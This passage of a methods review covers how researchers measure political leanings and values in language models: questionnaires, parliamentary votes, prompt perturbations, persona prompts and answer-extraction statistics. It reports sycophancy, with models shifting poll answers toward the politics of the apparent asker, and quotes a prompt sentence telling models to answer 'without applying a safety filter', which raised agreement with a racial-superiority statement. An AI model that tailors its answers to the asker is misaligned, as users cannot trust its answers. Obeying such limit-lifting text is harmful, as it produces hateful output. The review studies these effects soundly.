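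A language model can generate thousands of items for very little money. This lets a researcher cover many topics and phrasings, but the generating model then influences which controversies come up and how each side is presented. Ye and colleagues classify the 8,000 questions of Moore and colleagues as model-generated. Someone also has to check that an item written to measure security doesn't measure trust in the police instead. A few groups have built new value categories for models from the bottom up rather than adopting a theory of human values.

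### Opinion questions

Some studies take their questions from national polls. OpinionQA uses the American Trends Panel, and GlobalOpinionQA extends the approach to other countries. Election studies, such as the American National Election Studies and the German Longitudinal Election Study, add questions about parties, candidates and voting. Researchers usually analyse these items one by one, so they can report that a model agrees with a higher retirement age more often than German voters do without having to decide whether the model is left-wing. Some items, such as which party the respondent voted for last time, make little sense for a model unless the prompt assigns it a persona. Items about a candidate or a bill also quickly become outdated.

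The Political Compass Test combines a respondent's answers into a position on two axes, an economic one and a social one that runs from libertarian to authoritarian. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each of 62 propositions, with no neutral option. Some answers affect the final position more than others. The result is easy to plot, but models with the same coordinates can disagree about many policies. For example, a model that favours high taxes and light regulation could land in the centre, as could one that favours low taxes and heavy regulation.

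Scores on the test shift with moral outlook in the expected direction. Before the test, Yuan and colleagues gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire and told them that these described their own moral orientation. On axes 20 points long, the models scored on average 6.8 points closer to the authoritarian end and 2.9 points further right when the answers endorsed respect for authority than when they rejected it. Answers that endorsed care for others moved them 5.8 points left and 3.7 points toward libertarianism. The propositions therefore capture something that people would recognise as politics. But, as with value anchoring, a model could produce these shifts just by knowing which opinions usually accompany which morals.

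Voting-advice questionnaires compare respondents with actual parties instead of placing them on abstract axes. Before an election, voters visit a website and agree or disagree with a list of policy statements, and the site calculates which party's positions are closest to their answers. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used such questionnaires to test language models. Ye and colleagues cite the paper as one of several that found a left-libertarian lean, and as evidence that the bias differs from topic to topic, which a single left-right score would hide.

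These questionnaires typically contain only 20 to 65 statements, according to Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. Experts select the statements by hand. If they choose those that best separate the parties, which makes sense for advising voters, the questionnaire leaves out everything the parties agree on.

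### Parliamentary votes as items

Chen and colleagues used votes in parliament instead. They collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, along with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. They kept only the clauses that propose an action and left out the arguments for it. They had each model vote "for" or "against", with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions. The eight general models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and six open models with seven to nine billion parameters, all small or old by now. They also tested a Norwegian model on the Norwegian motions and a Spanish model on the Spanish ones.

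The simpler of the two analyses counted how often a model's votes matched each party's. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with right-wing conservative and far-right ones.

The other analysis placed models and parties on the same two scales. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on an economic left-right scale and on a cultural scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a party's two ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In tests that left out one party at a time, the regression explained 81 to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

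On this map, the models came out centre-left on economics, and the researchers conclude that they are also culturally liberal-progressive. The Dutch results don't fit the second conclusion very well, since the models scored around 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, near the Christian-democratic CDA, while the progressive parties scored around 1 to 2. A position near the middle is hard to interpret, because a model that voted with little regard to ideology would probably also land away from the extremes.

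The agreement rates may also be flawed. Chen and colleagues mention that some models strongly tended toward one answer. A model that nearly always votes "for" will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever the motions propose. Comparing each model with a program that always votes "for" would show how much of the pattern of agreement this tendency explains.

In a further experiment, the prompt named a party as the source of the motion, and the researchers went through all the parties while leaving the motion unchanged. They measured the effect of naming party $x$ as

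$$\mathrm{EBI}(x) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_i(x) - R_i(\text{none})\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of motions and $R_i$ is 1 if the model votes for motion $i$ and 0 if it votes against. If a party's name turns 50 of 1,000 votes from "for" to "against" and none the other way, the index is −5. The clearest negative values fell on conservative and far-right parties, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Positive values were mostly smaller and less systematic. Llama 2, for example, became more favourable to motions from Spanish parties of every kind.

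Using thousands of motions makes the result depend less on the wording of any one item. Including every motion from a period stops researchers from picking the ones they find interesting. But politicians decide what comes to a vote, and parties sometimes vote to hold a coalition together, a motive that doesn't apply to a model. The records are public, so the models' training data may include some of the motions and their results. The collection is automated, so researchers could rerun it and keep only motions from after a model's training.

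### Value questionnaires

The World Values Survey includes questions about family, abortion, trust, religion and politics. The best-known summary of the answers, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, has two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Inglehart and Welzel found these dimensions through factor analysis, a technique that identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The abortion question counts toward the first dimension, along with questions on God, national pride and respect for authority. An answer about abortion is an opinion on its own, but it can be part of a value score because people's answers to these questions vary together. Researchers who use this score for models should check that the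 models' answers show the same pattern.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire consists of short descriptions of people, for instance someone who thinks it important to live in safe surroundings. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them, and the score for a value is the average rating of its items. Some respondents give high ratings to nearly every portrait and others to hardly any. Schwartz therefore recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting the respondent's own average:

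$$c_k = s_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

Here $s_k$ is the raw score on value $k$, and $K$ is the number of values. In a simplified questionnaire with only two values, model X rates benevolence 6 and power 5, and model Y rates them 4 and 1. X's raw scores are higher than Y's on both values. X's average is 5.5 and Y's is 2.5, so the centred scores are +0.5 and −0.5 for X, and +1.5 and −1.5 for Y. Y's centred score for benevolence is higher because Y rated it further above power, although X gave benevolence the higher raw rating.

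After centring, a respondent's scores always add up to zero, so they can't show whether one respondent cares more about everything than another does. Centring also makes values look opposed to each other. With two values, the correlation between centred scores is exactly −1. With ten equally variable values, the correlations average −1/9, so researchers who report that a model treats two of them as opposites need a correlation clearly more negative than that.

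Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module comes from research on workplaces. Respondents rate, for example, how important time for private life and job security would be in an ideal job. Countries receive scores on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The scores are based on differences between a country's average answers to different questions, which largely removes the effect of a habit of rating everything as important. A country's individualism score is higher when its respondents rate time for private life above job security, and interesting work above a job that their family and friends respect.

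However, these scores apply only to countries, so a researcher who computes an individualism score from one model's answers is treating the model as a country. It would be more faithful to the instrument to have the model answer in the role of many different residents of a country, average the answers, and compare the result with that country's score.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has six questions on each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered, is when they judge right and wrong. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. The score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings. Much of the questionnaire concerns principles, so it can miss the gap between the principles models state and their judgements of particular cases.

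### Reading values off opinion items

Zhang and colleagues inferred Schwartz's ten values from 242 questions in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, rather than from any of Schwartz's own items. Each of 106 models answered every question in 625 versions of the prompt, about 150,000 queries per model. The prompts described situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, with five levels of each.

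To decide which values a question indicates, the researchers asked five language models and took the majority vote. They then turned the answers into ten value scores per model, and did the same for about 95,000 survey respondents. For people, the score on value $k$ is

$$v_k = \frac{1}{|Q_k|}\sum_{q \in Q_k} s_q$$

where $Q_k$ is the set of questions assigned to the value and $s_q$ is the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A respondent who says that friends are "very important" gets 1 for that question, and one who says "rather important" gets 0.66.

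The models' profiles lay close together and mostly far from those of people. Most models were further from their most similar country than the two most different countries are from each other. About 92% of the gap, measured as a squared distance, came from differences in average scores rather than in spread. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across prompts than any country's population varied from person to person. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the human respondents into five groups. Most of the models listed as closed-source came closest to the smallest group, 10.5% of respondents, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Describing a stressful situation shifted the models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism a lot, but those for universalism and benevolence very little. The researchers conclude that models have an intrinsic value system.

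This conclusion holds only if the questions indicate the values assigned to them. For the question about friends, all five language models chose stimulation and conformity. Benevolence seems the obvious choice, since the study defines it as concern for the welfare of close others. Stimulation and conformity also lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle, so one answer raises the scores for two values that should conflict. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. Four of the five are also among the models tested.

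Even a sensible assignment may not carry over from people to models. Someone who considers abortion justifiable may do so out of independence of mind, concern for others or indifference to tradition, whereas a model may give the same answer because its developer trained it to sound tolerant on contested topics. The researchers could at least have tested their assignments on people, since some earlier waves of the World Values Survey included a short set of Schwartz's portraits. Scores inferred from the other questions could have been compared with scores from the portraits.

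The scoring also raises doubts because, as printed, the formula for people takes an average, while the one for models adds up answers with plus and minus signs. If the calculations did differ in this way, some of the distance between models and people would come from the arithmetic. The study also doesn't describe any centring, which would correct for a respondent's general habit of giving high or low ratings. Nearly a quarter of the human respondents form a group that scores low on all ten values, and many of them may just avoid high ratings. Such habits would appear as a difference in average scores, which is where almost all of the gap between models and people lies.

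The finding that models resemble one another is more reliable, because the study applies the same assignments and formula to all of them. It also fits the earlier evidence that models behave similarly. But the study can't establish which values the models share.

### Which instrument suits which claim

It is best to settle the claim first and choose the instrument afterwards.

| Claim about a model | Suitable items | What the claim also needs |
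|---|---|---|
| It answers like the public of a certain country | National poll or election study | Human answers from the same period |
| It is closer to some parties than to others | Voting-advice statements or parliamentary motions | A comparison with always voting "for" |
| It leans left or right overall | Motions or statements on many topics, with the Political Compass Test as a rough first look | Separate results for each topic |
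| It treats parties unequally | The same motion under different party names | A version without a party name |
| It ranks one value above another | Schwartz's questionnaire | Centred scores, and new items for the same values |
| It reproduces the culture of a country | World Values Survey dimensions or Hofstede's survey | Many simulated residents, not one respondent |
| It stresses some moral concerns over others | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Judgements of particular cases |

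None of these instruments is enough to support a claim about effects on users, because few users will ever ask a model to choose between "agree" and "disagree".

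## Asking closed questions and checking that the answer is stable

A researcher who puts the retirement item to a model has to decide how to introduce the statement, whether to list "agree" or "disagree" first, how to label the options, and what to do if the model won't choose. Closed questions remain popular despite these complications. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the fixed format of the Political Compass Test loses the richness of open answers, but defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons. The comparisons are consistent only if trivial details of the prompt don't change the answers.

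### Whose answer the prompt asks for

A researcher can prompt a model for its default answer, for an imitation of a particular person, or for the spread of answers in a population. To get the default answer, the researcher leaves out any role and presents the item plainly.

Researchers use persona prompts to make a model imitate particular people. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) turned the demographic details of real participants in the American National Election Studies into short first-person descriptions. GPT-3 then completed each description, for instance with the candidate the person had voted for. The researchers found that the simulated answers matched the real ones fairly well across groups. To study views on pensions, a prompt might describe a 67-year-old retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican and then present the retirement item. A thousand such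 descriptions would produce a simulated poll, which is one way to estimate a population's answers. The other is to treat the model's answer distribution under a single prompt as a poll result.

Critics object that persona prompts understate the range of opinion within groups. Suppose 60% of retired teachers in Ohio oppose a higher retirement age. A model that has learned this may answer "disagree" for all of a hundred simulated teachers, because that is the most likely answer for each, even though 40 of them should answer differently. Bisbee and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem when they used ChatGPT to simulate participants in the same election studies. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little.

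Personas can also shift a model's answers in the wrong direction. Chatterjee and colleagues asked the eight open models to take the Political Compass Test in several political roles. In the role of an authoritarian leftist, the seven larger models on average moved left on 74% of economic items but toward the authoritarian end on only 48% of social items, where chance is 50%. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. A real authoritarian socialist might well do the same, so the test's scoring may explain part of the failure.

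The centrist role mainly made the same model's answers less extreme. The model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on about a quarter of items, down from about 60%, but the direction of its answers changed little.

### Instructions that force an answer

To score the Political Compass Test, a researcher needs the model to pick one of four answers for each proposition. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model choose. They gave ten models all 62 propositions with the four options but didn't tell them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most valid answers, but it didn't choose an option for about a quarter of the propositions.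 In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals.

The researchers then tried four ways of forcing a choice, from a plain "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included the threats. One Mistral model always complied. A study that forces answers may therefore describe only the models that comply more readily.

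Compliance has improved since. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) told six models from five developers to respond with exactly one letter, and discarded only 6.8% of replies in the first phase as unreadable. But the main objection of Röttger and colleagues still stands. If a model would normally present both sides, the side it picks when forced to choose may be weak evidence of what users will see. The forced choice may reveal a lean that also affects the model's balanced answers, but confirming this requires examining those answers.

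Reading token probabilities can also hide a refusal. Chatterjee and colleagues rescale the scores of the four answer labels into probabilities that sum to one. This always produces an answer, even if the model gave nearly all its probability to the beginning of a refusal.

An instruction can change the content of the answers too. In one prompt variant, Chatterjee and colleagues add a sentence telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversational tests, this sentence moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end of the social axis, by 0.6 to 3.1 points on a 20-point scale. Agreement with the statement about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. There seems to be little reason to treat the resulting score as more genuine than the score without the sentence.

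### Examples and language

Some researchers put one or more worked examples before the item, which Ma and colleagues say familiarises the model with the expected answer format. This is most useful for base models. However, an example that ends with "Answer: A" may also make the model more likely to pick A. Using an example on an unrelated subject, and varying the letter of its answer at random, reduces this risk.

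The effect of language varies considerably between studies. Chatterjee and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages and found that changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The political roles the models played mostly kept their positions relative to each other, so a libertarian leftist in Slovenian still resembled one in French. The shifts seem to come from translation and uneven training data, and there is little sign that the models adopt the political outlook of each language's speakers.

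In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found stronger effects with a different kind of question. They asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes between countries, such as Greece and Turkey's dispute over islands in the Aegean. For these disputes, they translated the prompts into the languages of both sides. Models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used, and changing the language shifted answers more effectively than any other change to the prompt. A plausible explanation for the stronger effects is that Greek and Turkish texts differ systematically in their positions on the Aegean, but not on whether schools should teach discipline. The use of machine translation for both the prompts and the replies may also have contributed.

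### Who seems to be asking

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that it affects questionnaire answers even when the prompt doesn't mention a user. They tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt didn't introduce a user, all six leaned left on the Political Compass Test, on a shorter political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and on 1,540 items from Pew's American Trends Panel.

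The researchers then took the 500 panel items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and put one sentence in front of each, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. Without the added sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of items, depending on the model. After "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", the share rose to between 85 and 93%. When the sentence named a conservative Republican instead, the share fell to between 14 and 43%. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and people's answers. The models had less room to shift left because they started near that end.

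Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual prompt isn't neutral, because the models already respond to an imagined left-leaning auditor. In a follow-up with 30 items, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked who was probably asking, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of their descriptions.

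The evidence that models adapt to the asker is strong, but the evidence that they imagine a left-leaning auditor is weaker. The models rated the imagined asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. A model might name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants simply because it treats that answer as correct. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student with civics homework moved answers to the 30 items less than a tenth as much as introducing the asker as a conservative Republican.

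Another difficulty is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could read as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this may contribute, but argue that it can't explain everything, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six). This argument isn't convincing, because models that started further left would also move further if every model simply gave typical Republican answers on request. Better evidence comes from a version in which the asker is a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It contains no hint that the model should play a role, and the answers still moved right, though less.

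A model that supports a higher retirement age when a pollster asks and opposes it when a trade unionist asks has no single default answer on the question. A measurement of default answers should therefore include several askers and report the answers for each.

### Testing one change at a time

What it means when an answer fails a perturbation test depends on what changed in the prompt.

| What changes | Example for the retirement item | What a failure suggests |
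|---|---|---|
| Option order | "Disagree" comes before "agree" | The model favours a position in the list |
| Option labels | A and B trade places, or become 1 and 2 | The model favours a label |
| Paraphrase | "What is your view" replaces "What is your opinion" | The answer depends on wording with no political content |
| Negation | "The retirement age should not be raised" | The model tends to agree, or disagree, with any statement |
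| Language | The item appears in German | The translation, or the texts in that language, change the answer |

Some changes of answer don't belong in such a table. Alali and colleagues also gave models an argument against their initial position and counted a change of side as inconsistency, although a good argument is a reason to change one's answer. Even a translation may change the question, since "the retirement age" in a French prompt may refer to the French pension system.

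#### Option order and labels

Suppose the retirement item has two options. With "agree" listed first, a model picks the first option with probability 0.8. With "disagree" first, it picks the first option with probability 0.7. The probability of "agree" is then 0.8 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and the average is

$$\frac{0.8 + (1 - 0.7)}{2} = 0.55$$

A researcher who used only one order of the answer options would have reported either strong support for a higher retirement age or clear opposition to it. Across both orders, the model picks "agree" with an average probability of 0.55 and the first option with an average probability of 0.75, so it leans slightly toward agreeing but prefers the first option much more strongly.

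Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in 43 models, from small early ones to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. For each question they shuffled the answers and measured how much more or less often than chance the model chose the option labelled A. All the models had a substantial bias of this kind, and it was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning didn't remove it. The bias persisted when A was no longer at the top of the list, so the label itself also had an effect.

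The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders and computed the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over $k$ options:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all are equally likely. In the retirement example, it is 0.72 with "agree" first, but 0.99 for the average of the two orders. Averaging also raised the entropy of the base models' answers, bringing it close to 1 on nearly every question. This was true both for sex, where the population splits almost evenly, and for having given birth in the past year, where most people answer "no". The apparent differences between models came mostly from differences in their biases toward certain positions and labels.

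Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers weren't much closer to people's. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to the human data, was closer to the census answers than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model has no sex and no health insurance, so an even split could be a reasonable response to questions about them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. Again, models appeared most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This may explain an earlier finding that base models best represent people with lower incomes and moderate politics, since these groups' answers are the closest to random. The results are a strong reason for caution about base models and small models, but they don't show that current large models answer at random. If those models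 did, the consistent shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found would be hard to explain.

Order effects can also make a model appear to hold a political position when its answers don't depend on the content of the propositions. Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed the scoring of the Political Compass Test and calculated the result for a model that always picks the first option. With the options in the usual order, this model would score more than four points from the centre on the social axis.

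#### Paraphrase

Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on the two models that complied best with forced choices, GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B. They wrote ten versions of the opening question and left the propositions and options unchanged. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but their positions within it moved a lot. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of the proposition, rather than how it perceived it, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. For each model, different wordings could produce positions further apart than those the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. For instance, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

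So the results were stable enough to support a claim about which quarter of the compass a model falls in, but not about its exact position. Developers have replaced both models, and newer ones may be more stable, but researchers have to check each one.

Some variation is inevitable, so the effect of a meaningful change to a question should be compared with the effect of a meaningless rewording. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for written legal analyses rather than closed questions. It tests whether models judge the same act of war differently when the two countries swap roles. Its baseline rewords only the opening sentence and leaves the countries alone, and even then the replies differed considerably. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points on a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, and only this extra difference can count as evidence of bias.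 The same comparison would suit closed questions. If naming a party as the source of a motion changes 8% of a model's votes, but a meaningless rewording changes 7%, the party's name has had little effect.

#### Negation

A respondent who agrees that the retirement age should be raised should disagree with the statement that it should not be raised. Some people don't, because they tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a negated version of the Political Compass Test. The model stayed in the same quadrant but appeared substantially more centrist, so the original wording had probably exaggerated its position.

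Writing a true opposite of a question is difficult. Alali and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, but someone can answer "yes" to both without contradiction.

The Political Compass Test doesn't balance its statements either. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements where agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer, 20 where it is the left-wing or libertarian answer, and 6 with no political direction. A model that tends to agree will therefore score too far to the right. This strengthens the finding that models lean left on the test, because a tendency to agree would have pushed their scores to the right.

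Some evidence suggests that the multiple-choice format itself encourages agreement. Röttger and colleagues also asked their two models to write a text, such as a blog post, taking a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice answers to mostly disagreeing in the written texts on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Acquiescence in the multiple-choice format would explain this, but so would a tendency to disagree in written texts.

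### Averaging over a designed set of prompts

The usual reply to these failures is that a measurement can be useful even if single answers are unstable. Survey researchers shuffle the order of options between respondents and accept that each answer contains some error. With models, the researcher can vary every feature of the prompt, average the results, and report how much each one changes the answers.

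Chatterjee and colleagues provide the most thorough example, with 300 configurations of the prompt. They varied eight features, which allows 134,400 combinations for prompts with a persona. They chose the 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which uses the settings of each feature about equally often, so each language occurs about 21 times and each of the five instructions about 60 times. Each configuration covers all 62 propositions, so testing one model in one role takes 18,600 evaluations.

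The researchers separate the variation in a score $C$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first part is the variation in a model's answers under the same prompt $s$, averaged over all prompts. The second is the variation between prompts. In the retirement example, let $C$ be 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in one order and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the other, which average to 0.185. The variance between the two orders is 0.0625, and the total is 0.2475. Repeating the prompt with the first order a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of 0.8, the rate of agreement in that order. This would make the error from the first part negligible but would not reduce the error from the second.

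Greedy decoding makes this harder to notice. The example model would then output "agree" every time in one order and "disagree" every time in the other. Each prompt would seem perfectly reliable, and all the variation would be between prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the larger models. As the temperature fell, answers to the same prompt became more uniform, but total variation stayed roughly the same because differences between prompts grew.

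After averaging, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. About 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers on each axis pointed in that direction, compared with the 50% expected from a model that ignored the propositions. This is a usable estimate of the lean, and formatting effects alone are unlikely to explain it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, sat near the centre of the compass because its answers hardly depended on the propositions, not because it held moderate views. Its answers pointed left or libertarian exactly half the time, and no persona moved it far.

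However, averaging across prompts removes only errors that cancel out. Putting each option first equally often balances a preference for the first position. But averaging can't remove the effect of an instruction to choose if every prompt contains one, or of the model imagining a pollster if every prompt reads like a poll. Reordering the statements also doesn't help if most of them lean politically right.

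The average also depends on which prompts go into it. Giving 14 languages equal weight makes sense for studying the effect of language, but few products have as many users writing in Slovenian as in English. Chatterjee and colleagues also include the sentence about the safety filter, which shifts the scores even though hardly any user would write it. Another researcher could leave it out and get a somewhat different position for the same model, and neither result would be wrong.

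An average can hide how much a model's answers vary across prompts. A model that agrees with a higher retirement age with probability 0.55 under every prompt has the same average as the model in the example, but only the model with the constant probability has a stable answer distribution. Researchers should report the spread across prompts next to the average, and for single items the results by order, wording and asker. This matters because stability differs a lot between issues. Alali and colleagues found that in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept the same stance under every kind of prompt. On some issues, such as whether the blockade of Qatar was justified, no kind of prompt changed any model's stance.

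A model's scores can vary less between prompts without being more accurate. When Chatterjee and colleagues let the Qwen models reason in writing before answering, the models' positions varied less between prompts, but they also moved left by a third of a point on average. The reasoning mode used different decoding settings, so either the reasoning or the settings could have caused these changes.

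Finally, a good average for one set of items may not carry over to another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested claims that a model is aligned with a particular culture in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They checked whether the result holds when the presentation changes, whether a model that resembles a culture on some issues also resembles it on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model take a culture's perspective. Leading models did poorly on all three tests. Averaging over prompts addresses sensitivity to presentation, but even if every answer were stable, a model's resemblance to a culture on some issues still wouldn't reliably extend to others.

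Röttger and colleagues recommend making local rather than global claims, and testing models in the way people will use them. For the retirement item, a local claim would be that a certain version of a model, when it had to pick one of two options, chose "agree" with an average probability of 0.55, and that the probability was 0.3 with one order of the options and 0.8 with the other.

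## Extracting an answer and comparing it with people's answers

There are several ways to estimate the probability that a model agrees with, for example, a higher retirement age, and they can give different numbers for the same model and prompt. Many studies then compare the model's answers with people's and report one score for how close they are. The score depends on the measure of distance, and a program that answers at random can score well.

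### Four ways to obtain an answer distribution

A common method reads the probabilities of the option labels. The prompt lists "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree", and the researcher records the logit $z$ of each label at the point where the answer should begin. A softmax over the labels alone turns the logits into an answer distribution:

$$p_i^{\text{token}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{z_j}}$$

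One run of the model gives the whole distribution, without any sampling error. But, as with Chatterjee's rescaled scores, the result can hide a refusal. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 3%, "B" 1%, and "I" 90%, where "I" begins a reply such as "I don't take sides." Rescaling raises the probability of "A" to 75%, so the model appears to agree. Reporting the labels' total probability before rescaling, which is only 4% here, would help readers notice the refusal.

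The researcher can also score each complete answer, such as "A. Agree", by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. For an answer $i$ with $n_i$ tokens, the perplexity and the resulting distribution are

$$\text{ppl}_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)^{-1/n_i} \qquad p_i^{\text{seq}} = \frac{1/\text{ppl}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{ppl}_j}$$

This works for base models, which don't need to follow any instruction. Refusals disappear again, because only the listed answers receive a score.

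The inverse of the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and using it flattens the distribution over answers. Suppose the label "A" (agree) has a probability of 0.8 and "B" (disagree) 0.2, and each answer has two more tokens with probabilities close to 1, since the model only has to copy them from the prompt. The inverse perplexities are then about 0.93 and 0.58, which gives 61% for "agree" and 39% for "disagree" instead of 80% and 20%. Longer options also gain an advantage, because the extra copied tokens raise their average.

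The two methods above need token probabilities, but counting the answers in repeated runs needs only the text of the replies. Counting also shows how often the model refuses, and the researcher has to decide how to treat those refusals. If a model agrees in 30 runs, disagrees in 10 and declines to answer in 60, dropping the refusals gives 75% agreement. Dividing them equally between the two options gives 60%. It seems best to report all three counts, because neither percentage shows that the model declined in most runs.

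Finally, the researcher can ask the model for a percentage for each option and then rescale the percentages to add up to 100. A single reply gives a whole distribution. However, a model that writes "60% agree" won't necessarily choose "agree" in 60 runs out of 100. The stated percentages may describe what the model has learned about public opinion better than they describe its own answers. A refusal shows up only if the model rejects the task or the researcher provides a category for refusals.

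Reasoning before the answer complicates all four methods. By the time the model reaches the label, its written reasoning has often settled the matter, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1. The overall probability of an answer $y$ is an average over all the lines of reasoning $r$ that the model might have produced:

$$P(y) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(y \mid r)$$

Reading the label probabilities or scoring whole answers after one piece of reasoning $r$ gives only $P(y \mid r)$, the probability of each answer $y$ given that reasoning. Counting answers across runs averages over the reasoning automatically, as long as every run generates its own. Stated percentages can also change with the reasoning, so they need averaging over several runs.

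### Why a few samples mislead

Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 are a common setting for counting. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, point out that an option with a probability of 10% then has an 81% chance of never appearing. With two options, the calculation is short. At temperature 1, the chance of missing the option five times in a row is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 also makes the option rarer:

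$$\frac{0.1^{1/0.7}}{0.1^{1/0.7} + 0.9^{1/0.7}} \approx 0.042$$

The chance of missing it is now $0.958^5 \approx 0.81$. In about four out of five such series, the researcher would conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

It takes 29 samples at temperature 1, and 71 at temperature 0.7, to have a 95% chance of seeing the option at least once. More samples don't remove the effect of temperature. In a thousand runs at 0.7, the option would still appear only about 4% of the time.

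In a review of earlier studies, Libovický found that most sampled between one and ten answers. In Libovický's tests with Llama 3, the difference between the model's average answers and people's stabilized after about 100 samples. Comparing whole distributions required several hundred.

### How the methods perform

Shen and colleagues used 206 questions from the World Values Survey to compare three ways of extracting an answer from a model: using option labels, using whole answers, and counting the answers in generated texts. They tested ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families, along with base versions of some of them. For the counts, they sampled ten replies at temperature 1.

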